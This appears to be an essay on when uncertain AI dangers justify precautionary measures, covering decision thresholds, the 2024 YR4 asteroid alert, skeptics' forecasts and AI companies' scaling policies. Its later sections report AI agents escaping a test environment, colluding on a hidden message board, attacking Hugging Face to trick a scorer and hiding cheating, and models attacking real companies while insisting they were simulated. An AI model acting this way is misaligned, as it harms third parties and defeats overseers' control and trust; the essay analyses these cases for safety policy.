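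Which reason is stronger depends on people's attitudes to risk. Economists measure risk aversion as −*v*″/*v*′, where *v* is the function that turns consumption into well-being. They measure *prudence*, the motive to save against an uncertain future, as −*v*‴/*v*″. Gollier and colleagues found that better information leads to earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. In a common family of these functions, risk aversion at consumption *x* is *γ*/*x* and prudence is (*γ* + 1)/*x*, so the condition reduces to *γ* < 1. Published estimates of *γ* range from 0.1 to 100, so the condition may or may not hold.

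Irreversibility strengthens the case for precaution. In one simulation, with *γ* = 0.5, better information cut early consumption from 10 to 4. When people could not reduce the stock of the substance faster than it decayed, early consumption fell to less than 2. With *γ* = 2 and no such constraint, better information increased early consumption.

These results concern whether expecting to learn more later is itself a reason to do more now. Even if it isn't, a society might have plenty of reason to act because the harm is likely or large.

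Safeguards can be irreversible too. Gollier and colleagues cite Charles Kolstad's observation that a society cannot quickly undo an investment in pollution control if it later learns that the pollution does little damage. In *Irreversibilities and the timing of environmental policy*, Pindyck treats a policy's sunk cost as a reason to wait and permanent damage as a reason to act. According to Sims in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, sunk costs often have the larger effect.

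That finding comes from environmental economics and may not hold for the worst AI catastrophes, but the reasoning applies to AI too. A developer that builds a heavily guarded data center cannot recover most of the money if the danger proves imaginary. A government that sets up a licensing agency may find the agency hard to close. People at the Tokyo symposium on mirror life made this kind of argument when they worried that regulations would be hard to lift. Irreversibility can therefore be a reason to delay both publishing a model's weights and building the guarded data center.

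### How quickly to adopt a risky technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied these ideas to AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, it comes at a random time and does damage in proportion to the new technology's capabilities. Some sectors that switch cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest schools as an example, since it may be impossible to remove language models from secondary education even if they turn out to harm learning.

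Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In the main example, the initial probability is 20%, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive if it is coming at all, and half of the sectors that have switched are stuck. After 20 quiet years, the probability would be about 8%. The best plan is to begin with the sectors where a disaster would do least damage and expand as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, and almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8%.

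If the potential damages are large, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Also, when a technology improves quickly, more of its value lies in the distant future, so a short delay loses relatively little of it. In sectors where a disaster would cost less than the technology produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

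Companies in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage, like the developer who counted $5 billion of a $100 billion loss. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax set separately for each sector could correct this. If regulators can't set such taxes, they could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

The figures of 40 and 60 years follow from assumed numbers and should not be read as forecasts or targets. Acemoglu and Lensman themselves advise caution. The assumption that matters most for AI is that people learn about the danger at the same rate however widely they use the technology. If they instead discover problems mainly through use, slowing adoption also slows learning, which weakens the case for delay. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that this might justify experiments in a few sectors.

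### When nobody trusts the probabilities

Some people think numerical estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to use in any formula. One alternative is the *maximin* rule, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

Maximin is a bad rule for most decisions. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Someone who follows maximin takes the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on John Rawls, argued in 2006 that the rule is reasonable only if four conditions hold:

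- Nobody can know the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that the rule rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The last condition is close to the requirement that a danger be a live possibility. According to Hopster, it is also the only point on which all scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree.

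Gardiner's conditions plausibly hold for a government rule that makes developers guard the weights of their most capable models against theft, if the worst case is a biological attack and the guarding costs little. They don't hold for a ten-year halt to AI development, because many people care a great deal about the medicines and prosperity they might lose. The conditions therefore lead to much the same conclusion as the threshold formula, although they use no probabilities.

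People can have grounds for concern about worst cases even when they know the probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes pessimism about probabilities that nobody can determine from a general policy of giving bad outcomes extra weight. If a panel of experts produced credible probabilities for an AI danger, Gardiner's first condition would fail, but a cautious public could still give the worst outcomes extra weight by treating *L* as larger than its value in money.

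Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that strong forms of precaution give no guidance. If people must avoid any action that might cause serious harm, they can neither regulate nor decline to regulate, because both carry risks. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein uses the example of arsenic in American drinking water, which in the worst case might have killed over 100 people a year. But a stricter limit could also do harm, for instance if it made public water so expensive that some households switched to untested private wells.

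Gardiner's conditions partly answer this objection, because requiring outcomes to be realistic rules out dangers that people have merely invented, on either side. But both options can carry realistic dangers. If releasing a model could realistically help someone start a pandemic, and withholding it could realistically leave doctors without the means to stop one, no option guarantees an acceptable minimum, so the conditions aren't met and the rule doesn't apply. Gardiner sensibly avoids paralysis by applying the rule to fewer cases, but people will have to go back to estimating probabilities for some of the hardest choices about AI.

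When the possible loss is vast, even a tiny probability can justify an expensive measure. Suppose a measure costs $50 billion and would halve the probability of a disaster. If the disaster would cause a $100 billion loss, it would have to be certain for the measure to break even. If the loss were $1,000 trillion, a probability of 0.01% would be enough, and if someone counted human extinction as an infinite loss, any probability above zero would be enough. Anyone who could describe a big enough disaster could then justify almost any measure.

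Requiring evidence and asking whether the measure could just as easily cause the disaster rule out many such arguments, but not all. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Resnik wants precautions only against "plausible and serious" threats but accepts that a plausible threat may be extremely unlikely.

Governments sometimes set a minimum probability for the risks they assess. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that officials consider less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year or that lie more than two years ahead. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) object in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that these limits exclude the kind of new and uncertain risk that AI poses. Their objection to the two-year limit is convincing, since some precautions take longer than that to prepare, but their objection to the minimum probability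 is less so, because they also say that some forecasts put AI risks well above it.

A danger with a little evidence behind it and a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction would still be a hard case. Most disputes about AI involve higher probabilities. Acemoglu and Lensman chose their 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk, about 10%, from a survey of AI experts.

### An asteroid with a 1% chance of hitting Earth

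In *There is no core to precaution*, another critic of Gardiner uses the example of navigation to argue that precaution consists of many different practices that no single rule captures. Astronomers' plans for dangerous asteroids, which they had to use in 2025, fit this description.

Two international bodies share the work. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) brings together people who track asteroids, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies that might have to deflect one. In SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018), they set different conditions for different actions:

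| Action | Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a warning | Above 1% | Over 10 meters | Any |
| Start planning space missions | Above 1% | Over 50 meters | Within 50 years |
| Start preparing on the ground | Above 10% | Over 20 meters | Within 20 years |

The 1% threshold for asteroid warnings is a compromise between alarming people needlessly and telling them too late. Space missions need a long lead time, so planning for them also starts at 1%. Preparation on the ground can wait until 10%, when astronomers can work out which parts of the Earth are at risk.

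In December 2024 a telescope in Chile spotted an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that was probably 40 to 90 meters across. On January 27, 2025, its estimated chance of hitting Earth on December 22, 2032 passed 1%. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issued a warning two days later, as SpaceDaily (2025) reported. It was the network's first, according to the notes of IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025). At that meeting, on February 4, the committee decided to notify governments again if the probability rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid became too faint to observe that spring.

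The estimate kept rising and peaked at 3.1% on February 18. The European Space Agency, whose figure that day was 2.8%, had expected a rise because new observations were shrinking the region where the asteroid might be in 2032, and the Earth took up a growing share of what remained (ESA, 2025). Further observations showed that the asteroid would miss. The probability was below 1% by February 21, and three days later IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put it at 0.004% and ended the alert.

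The warning about asteroid 2024 YR4 was not a mistake. If astronomers' estimates are accurate, about 99 in 100 asteroids with a 1% chance of hitting Earth will miss. IAWN's initial warning to governments, *Potential Impact Notification 2024 YR4*, said that the probability might rise to tens of percent but would more likely drop back below 1%. The response was mostly telescope time and messages between agencies. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) called the episode an invaluable chance to test the procedures.

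The size condition was harder to apply, because mission planning was supposed to begin for asteroids over 50 meters and nobody knew whether 2024 YR4 was that big. SMPAG's steering committee met at the end of January and decided it was too early to start planning. Even a numerical trigger leaves room for discretion when one of its inputs is uncertain, and most of the inputs to a trigger for AI would be uncertain.

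AI is also a harder case than the asteroid because estimates of its dangers rest much more on judgment, and the companies that run many of the tests have money at stake. Three centers calculated the asteroid's path from shared observations and the same laws of motion, and none of them stood to profit from a particular answer. They also knew that more observations were coming within weeks.

### Graded triggers

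The most useful feature of the asteroid plan is that it ties different levels of evidence to different actions. The threshold formulas show why AI triggers should do the same. For a danger that would cause a $100 billion loss, and measures that would each prevent half of it, the thresholds are:

| Cost of the measure | Threshold if the choice is now or never | Threshold if a test will settle the question and a tenth of the loss falls first |
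|---|---|---|
| $0.02 billion | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| $0.2 billion | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| $2 billion | 4% | 29% |
| $20 billion | 40% | 80% |
| $50 billion | 100% | Never worth it |

Suppose a group of experts agree only that the danger is a real possibility, and the most skeptical of them puts its probability at 1%. All of them should support the $0.02 billion measure, and also the $0.2 billion one if it can't wait or if they could cheaply reverse it. The skeptic has no reason to support anything more expensive. Agreement that a danger is possible can therefore justify cheap, reversible measures without justifying costly ones.

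A regulator could plan for this by setting several triggers for the same danger. It might require more testing, closer monitoring and prompt incident reports once there is agreement that the danger is a serious possibility. It might impose a long delay on a model's release only if skeptics also put the danger's probability at several percent, or if a test result narrowed the dispute. It might order a stop to training only if there were strong evidence that the danger is real. The levels would depend on the size of the harm, since a loss ten times as large would divide the now-or-never thresholds by ten.

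Mengesha and colleagues offer some evidence that people can choose the cheaper measures before they agree on probabilities. The researchers rated 13 things a government might need to do in an AI crisis, across a range of scenarios, and ranked them under several decision rules. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under every rule except one, which counted only measures capable of stopping the crisis. Under that rule, mobilizing institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing models already in use ranked first, at 32%. The ratings were a small pilot by the researchers themselves, so the figures are only suggestive. But they point to a risk that governments using graded triggers may take the easy measures and never prepare the ones that would stop a disaster. Planning an emergency shutdown costs far less than carrying one out, so it can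 be included among the cheaper measures. SMPAG's rules similarly call for planning a deflection mission long before it has to launch.

Mengesha and colleagues also warn that disputes over whether a threshold has been crossed can block action, and a plan with more triggers gives people more to dispute. Clear rules for lifting measures would make some of these disputes less bitter. IAWN had decided in advance when its alert would end, and ended it within days of the probability falling below 1%. If an AI measure has no such rule, skeptics have good reason to treat it as permanent, count its full cost, and demand a higher probability before they accept it.

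## What skeptics of AI risk already concede

Whether agreement that an AI danger is possible can justify risk measures, and how strong those measures can be, depends on what skeptics accept. Some have given probabilities for such dangers, and others have signed joint statements with people they usually argue against.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an *adversarial collaboration* on AI, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 11 skeptics and 11 concerned experts tried to explain their disagreement about an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the collapse of civilization. Nine of the skeptics were *superforecasters*, people with strong records at predicting world events. The concerned experts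 were recruited through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median skeptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31. The participants looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by about 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk through 2100.

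| Question | Median skeptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same chance, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI outthinks humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance that AI does humanity severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

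The concerned group lowered its estimates by five points, and the skeptics hardly changed theirs. Many participants did not attribute any change they made to the arguments.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarize the other's case well. Different expectations for the next few years explained little of it either. One of the questions most likely to narrow the gap was whether METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI model had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer would be expected to close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

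Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to broader assumptions. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The skeptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, but said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views.

Many skeptics nevertheless considered their own forecasts worryingly high, and even the median skeptic's 0.12% can justify expensive measures. Suppose an existential catastrophe counted as a loss of only $100 trillion, roughly a year of world economic output. If the choice were now or never, a $50 billion measure that prevented half of that loss would have an action threshold of 0.1%, so the median skeptic should narrowly support it. But someone who expects humans to remain in charge until 2450 can expect plenty of warning.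 If only a hundredth of the loss would occur before a decisive test, the threshold for acting now would rise to about 9%. The skeptics' dates may therefore matter as much to policy as their probabilities.

### What they grant about capabilities

The two groups agreed almost exactly on how likely very capable AI was, but disagreed about what it would do and how soon. The skeptics expected AI to take much longer to surpass humans at everything, and some pointed out that a machine that thinks well may still be unable to do much in the physical world.

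Forecasters also worry far more about lesser disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute put such questions to a larger panel between May 19 and June 10, 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median AI expert gave 62%. Most of the skeptics in 2023 were superforecasters, so on this question the usual skeptics were slightly more worried than the experts.

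Fifty deaths is a low threshold, however, and the cause need not be a dangerous capability. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. They named deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Hadshar reports that in an earlier tournament, in 2022, superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% and domain experts put it at 12%.

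Superforecasters have also raised their expectations of AI in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the same people's answers in 2025 and 2026 on how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a scale where credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the gap between them. The scale measures importance, not danger, so this is only indirect evidence about risk.

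### What they grant about misalignment

Two well-known publications from April 2025 took opposite views of AI's future. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity did. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, described a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon far surpass humans. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explained why a middle ground between the two was hard to find.

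That July, several of the authors spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term, and were surprised to find none. In November, Asterisk published their joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini had drafted. Both sides agreed that nobody has solved alignment, and that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests miss. "People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and act accordingly," they wrote. In particular, they agreed that people should not give AI systems enough power to cause a catastrophe if the systems turn out to be misaligned.

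Narayanan and Kapoor accept as fact, not just as a possibility, that today's systems sometimes fail to behave as their developers intend. They still doubt that this will lead to disaster, because they expect other ways of controlling AI to work. *AI 2027* predicts that those controls will fail as AI becomes more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a shortage of real-world data and experience would slow any AI that tried to improve itself, though they acknowledge that "our whole thesis might be wrong".

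The joint statement does not settle whether catastrophic misalignment is a "speculative" risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor had classed it in their original essay. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written by members of the *AI 2027* team at the AI Futures Project, objected to creating such a category and then giving it low priority. Someone can treat every system as possibly misaligned and still regard an AI takeover as speculation, so agreement about possible misalignment should not be reported as agreement about takeover.

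Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, appears to concede less. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that he puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at effectively zero. Someone who gives that estimate could still think that a model might hack into a bank. The paper's survey also found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were the least worried. Their lack of knowledge may explain some of this, but people who worry about a danger also have more reason to read about it.

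Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, has debated LeCun many times. *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) puts the burden of proof on skeptics. Bengio argues that nobody knows how to make an AI smarter than humans behave as intended, so people should want very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about. Bengio also says that the possibility of such AI "cannot be ruled out". On its own, this is the kind of argument Birch considers too weak, because nobody can rule out much about future AI. Bengio's case is stronger where it rests on evidence, such as the steady rise in AI abilities and experiments in which systems tampered with their own rewards.

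### The break-in at Hugging Face

Skeptics had asked for demonstrations. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study how the agents behaved. The researchers worked at OpenAI for six days, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

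METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other were communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, summarizes the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Their most common stated reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had already found a way to cheat, but wrongly believed that the scorer would fail them if it detected the cheating. Some agents agreed to end their own runs early to gather information for the rest.

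Agents also tried to hide evidence of cheating, but rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. In one of the worst cases, an agent proposed a malicious change to some software under a misleading description. At least one agent recognized the attack as malicious and did not take part.

This incident is strong evidence that a model which learns to cheat may do serious harm outside the task. Earlier evidence for this came mostly from experiments researchers had arranged, but here the victim was a real company. The incident is much weaker evidence that models have lasting aims of their own, since almost everything the agents did was aimed at getting a better score.

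The investigation covered only one week, although the agents had been using such message boards since May. The investigators could not question the model behind most of the activity, and OpenAI could redact what they wrote, as readers pointed out in comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. To get through the transcripts in time, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models, one of which had played a small part in the attack. In one case the analysis made a malicious act sound more innocent than it was. These limits make it less certain how rare deception was, but they hardly affect the finding that hundreds of agents joined in.

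### Anthropic's change of mind

Another developer, Anthropic, first explained a similar set of incidents as something close to ordinary error. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, the company disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during hacking tests. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a setup error had given them access. Because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated, Anthropic concluded that they had attacked real targets by mistake.

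In September, Anthropic (2026) withdrew that explanation and added a fourth incident. Its researchers had restarted the models at various points in the recorded incidents and changed the evidence they saw. When the signs that the internet was real were clearer, Claude Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often but acted much the same. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed the same evidence, piece by piece, to fresh copies of the model that had no stake in the task, and those copies were much more likely to recognize a real system.

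Anthropic concluded that the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and that they would do harm to complete a task. These faults varied between models. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission, and it attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that it lacked permission. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

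Anthropic found no sign that the models had coordinated with each other, pursued any goal beyond the task, or tried to evade oversight. It called the faults more serious instances of known problems. Companies rarely gain by calling their own products misaligned, so the correction deserves some trust, but Anthropic chose the tests and the wording. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

The episode is also a reason for caution about the Hugging Face findings. Anthropic admitted that it had relied too much on what its models said they believed. The investigators learned about the agents' motives at OpenAI mainly from the agents' own written reasoning, and they could not run the same kind of experiment on the main model.

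### Was it just bad engineering?

Some people explained the Hugging Face break-in without appealing to misalignment. In Every's *Agents Find a Way* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dan Shipper, compared such attacks to leaks, not heists. Shipper argued that OpenAI had taken a model trained to be unusually persistent, removed its safeguards against hacking, and asked it to hack, so it naturally used whatever openings it found. Shipper named the model as GPT-5.6 Sol. Investigators later estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for only about 5% of the activity, but the model mainly responsible was also unusually persistent.

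The test's design may also have contributed. One reader of the investigators' report noted their estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs could not be broken into in the intended way. An agent given one of those programs could succeed only by cheating.

These explanations are probably right but incomplete, and anyone who offers them accepts the capability claim in full. They also fit one of the misalignment hypotheses fairly well. Poor containment explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why hundreds of them attacked it when nobody had asked them to. If ordinary mistakes in training and testing can produce such behavior, more of it is likely, because developers will keep making mistakes. Anthropic takes both explanations seriously. It believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated, but also says its models should behave well when other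 protections fail.

Others denied that anything important had happened. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, describes people who called the attack a marketing stunt, said that a program cannot intend anything, or blamed the science fiction in its training data. The first claim is hard to believe because the incident involved law enforcement and a hacked business partner. The other two may be true, but they don't make the attack less dangerous.

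It is hard to find a prominent skeptic who changed position because of the incidents. The clearest admission of surprise came from Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, who called the attack a "major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The forecasts of May and June came before the attack, so they cannot show whether skeptical forecasters have since changed their views. Those forecasters said in 2023 that demonstrations would change their minds, and asking them again would be an easy way to find out whether the attack did.

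### If skeptics already agree, what is left to trigger?

If skeptics accepted long ago that a danger is possible, a trigger that requires their agreement has already been met. This objection succeeds against a broad trigger. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed in 2025 that any AI system might be misaligned, so a trigger with that wording would apply to every model, and developers could not use it to decide when to do more. The agreement can still support permanent precautions, which the joint statement recommends.

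Triggers are more useful when the hypothesis is about a particular model and kind of harm. Before July 2026, a skeptic could reasonably have doubted that a model would attack real companies while insisting that the companies were simulated. After Anthropic's experiments, that is very hard to doubt of Mythos 5. The same skeptic might want more evidence about the two newer models, because in those tests they took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated.

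Broad agreement also has some value in political argument, because people sometimes treat expert disagreement as a reason to do nothing. One reader was grateful that the joint statement made that harder. But a concession in an essay doesn't commit anyone to anything, and people may concede less readily once conceding has burdensome consequences.

### One possibility, opposite policies

Bengio, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that nobody has solved alignment, but they draw different conclusions. Bengio thinks it may be worth slowing down, and curing cancer a little later, to learn how to control the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor favor *resilience*, which means strengthening society so it can withstand attacks and accidents. In their original essay, they argued against trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because that would create single points of failure.

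The break-in produced a similar split within days. The Trump administration had made American developers limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release, so Hugging Face could not use the best American models to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones. Nvidia responded by forming an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organizations to share open security tools. Ella Markianos, writing in the same issue of Platformer, sees a clear argument for keeping open models available to defenders, but thinks a freely available model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos might help hackers more than defenders.

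Both sides of this dispute accept that AI agents can break into companies. They disagree about whether restricting access to powerful models would prevent more attacks than it would enable by weakening defenders. Agreeing that the danger is possible doesn't settle this, because both sides are trying to reduce the same danger.

There is much more agreement on measures that help people find out what is happening in AI development. The joint statement calls for developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. It also calls for stronger whistleblower protection and warns against rapid AI progress in secret. It supports one stricter rule, that current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as data centers or nuclear weapons. Following that rule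 could become expensive as companies hand more work to AI.

A much larger group of experts split at a similar point. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI put 98 statements to 166 experts in September and October 2024. Most agreed that when a model crosses a threshold, the company should disclose this publicly and inform key stakeholders, but they did not agree on what else it should do.

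The experts also agreed that neither companies nor governments should set a threshold alone, that outsiders should be able to verify it, and that authorities should be able to enforce it. They were divided on how to justify any particular threshold and on how much weight to give the computing power used in training. Some liked this measure because it is easy to check, while others thought that developers could game it and that it would soon be out of date. But they widely agreed that computing power alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable.

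Schuett and colleagues warn that their questions may have made thresholds seem desirable, since they never directly asked whether thresholds were a good idea. Many respondents came from the OECD's own network of AI policy experts, and all of them answered before the incidents of 2026. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still describes a lack of stable scientific consensus in the field. A government could cite broad expert support for requiring companies to disclose that a model had crossed a threshold, but much less for any particular rule about what they must do next.

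## Triggers that fire when a danger cannot be ruled out

Some AI companies have set capability thresholds and decided for themselves what to do when a model approaches one. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The difficult cases have been models for which it was unclear whether they had crossed a threshold.

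### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stronger set of safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that a model reaches the threshold for these safeguards if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

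Anthropic used a rule-out standard, applying the safeguards both to models that had reached the threshold and to models it had not yet found to be sufficiently far below it. The company adopted this burden of proof in October 2024. It had previously relied on tests chosen in advance, but came to think that these might miss new risks or be too cautious, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

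The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold to go without the new safeguards. Opus 4 did clearly better on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from it reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. These results did not show that Opus 4 could help somebody make a weapon. Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 and described the safeguards as a precaution, although its own rule all but required them once the company could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold.

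The main new safeguard was a set of *classifiers*, language models that monitor users' requests and Claude's answers to block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. They target universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's limits. Anthropic worried less about someone extracting a single fact, because making a weapon takes long and repeated help. The company also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks and let vetted organizations apply for exemptions.

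Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model's weights. One of them limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The weights take up so much space that a thief would need a long time to copy them, which gives the company a chance to notice. (That same month, Anthropic had narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.)

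Anthropic expected the classifiers to add moderately to its computing costs and to block some legitimate requests. It could also remove the safeguards if it later found that the model was below the threshold. Because the drawbacks were limited and reversible, the measure could be justified even at a low probability of danger, though it took a lot of work. Holden Karnofsky, who later led a rewrite of the policy, says many teams had to cooperate to make Claude hard to jailbreak. He doubts the company would have managed it without the policy, but is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

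In February 2026, nine months after Opus 4 launched, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, and that a well-resourced randomized trial had not changed this, though its results were not yet public. He may have meant Hong and colleagues' inconclusive trial of novices in the laboratory. Opus 4 kept its safeguards under Anthropic's standard, but a rule-in standard would have left it without them given a result like that.

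Nobody has shown whether Opus 4 was above the threshold, and the question matters less now that there are much more capable models. The decision still looks reasonable given what Anthropic knew, and it meant the company had tested its classifiers before it needed them for stronger models.

OpenAI took a similar approach. In June 2025, as its models approached the level of biological ability that it calls High, it announced stronger safeguards and more testing. The next month it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the system as High, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

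### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic had another threshold, called AI R&D-4, for models that could do AI research. A model would reach this threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to write an *affirmative case*, a document that identifies the most immediate risks from a model pursuing unintended aims and explains how the company has reduced them.

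On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross this threshold. But it admitted that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had noticed the same problem with Claude Opus 4.5, and had promised a *sabotage risk report* on every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the Opus 4.6 report the same day as the announcement.

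With Opus 4, Anthropic treated its doubt as enough to require the full set of safeguards. With Opus 4.6, it decided that the model was below the threshold but conceded that the judgment was shaky, and it still wrote a report close to what the threshold would have required. This was easy to justify because a report takes little more than staff time. A report doesn't stop a misaligned model from doing harm, though writing one can reveal which safeguards are missing.

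### Why misalignment is harder to write a trigger for

Anthropic used a capability threshold, AI R&D-4, to decide when to examine misalignment, and it had a good reason. Misalignment is harder to demonstrate than a capability because it concerns how a model would behave in many situations, most of which testers can't create, such as one in which the model has real power and knows it. If a developer set a limit on how often a model misbehaves in tests, the developer could meet it by choosing easy tests, and the model could meet it by behaving well whenever it recognizes a test.

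Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, illustrates the difficulty. Its argument that misalignment poses little risk depends on eight main claims, two of which divide into four more. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody at Anthropic knows about. The company supports the second claim partly with its experience of earlier models and partly with tests of the current ones. It also acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that their tendencies might change suddenly as it trains larger ones. Two people could accept every test result and still disagree about several of the claims.

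It is also less clear what safeguards a misalignment trigger should require. If a model might help someone make a virus, its developer can block certain questions about viruses. But a misaligned model could do harm during almost any task, so the safeguards have to cover its ordinary work. Anthropic's suggestions include monitoring what models do inside the company, reviewing the code they write, and limiting what they can access.

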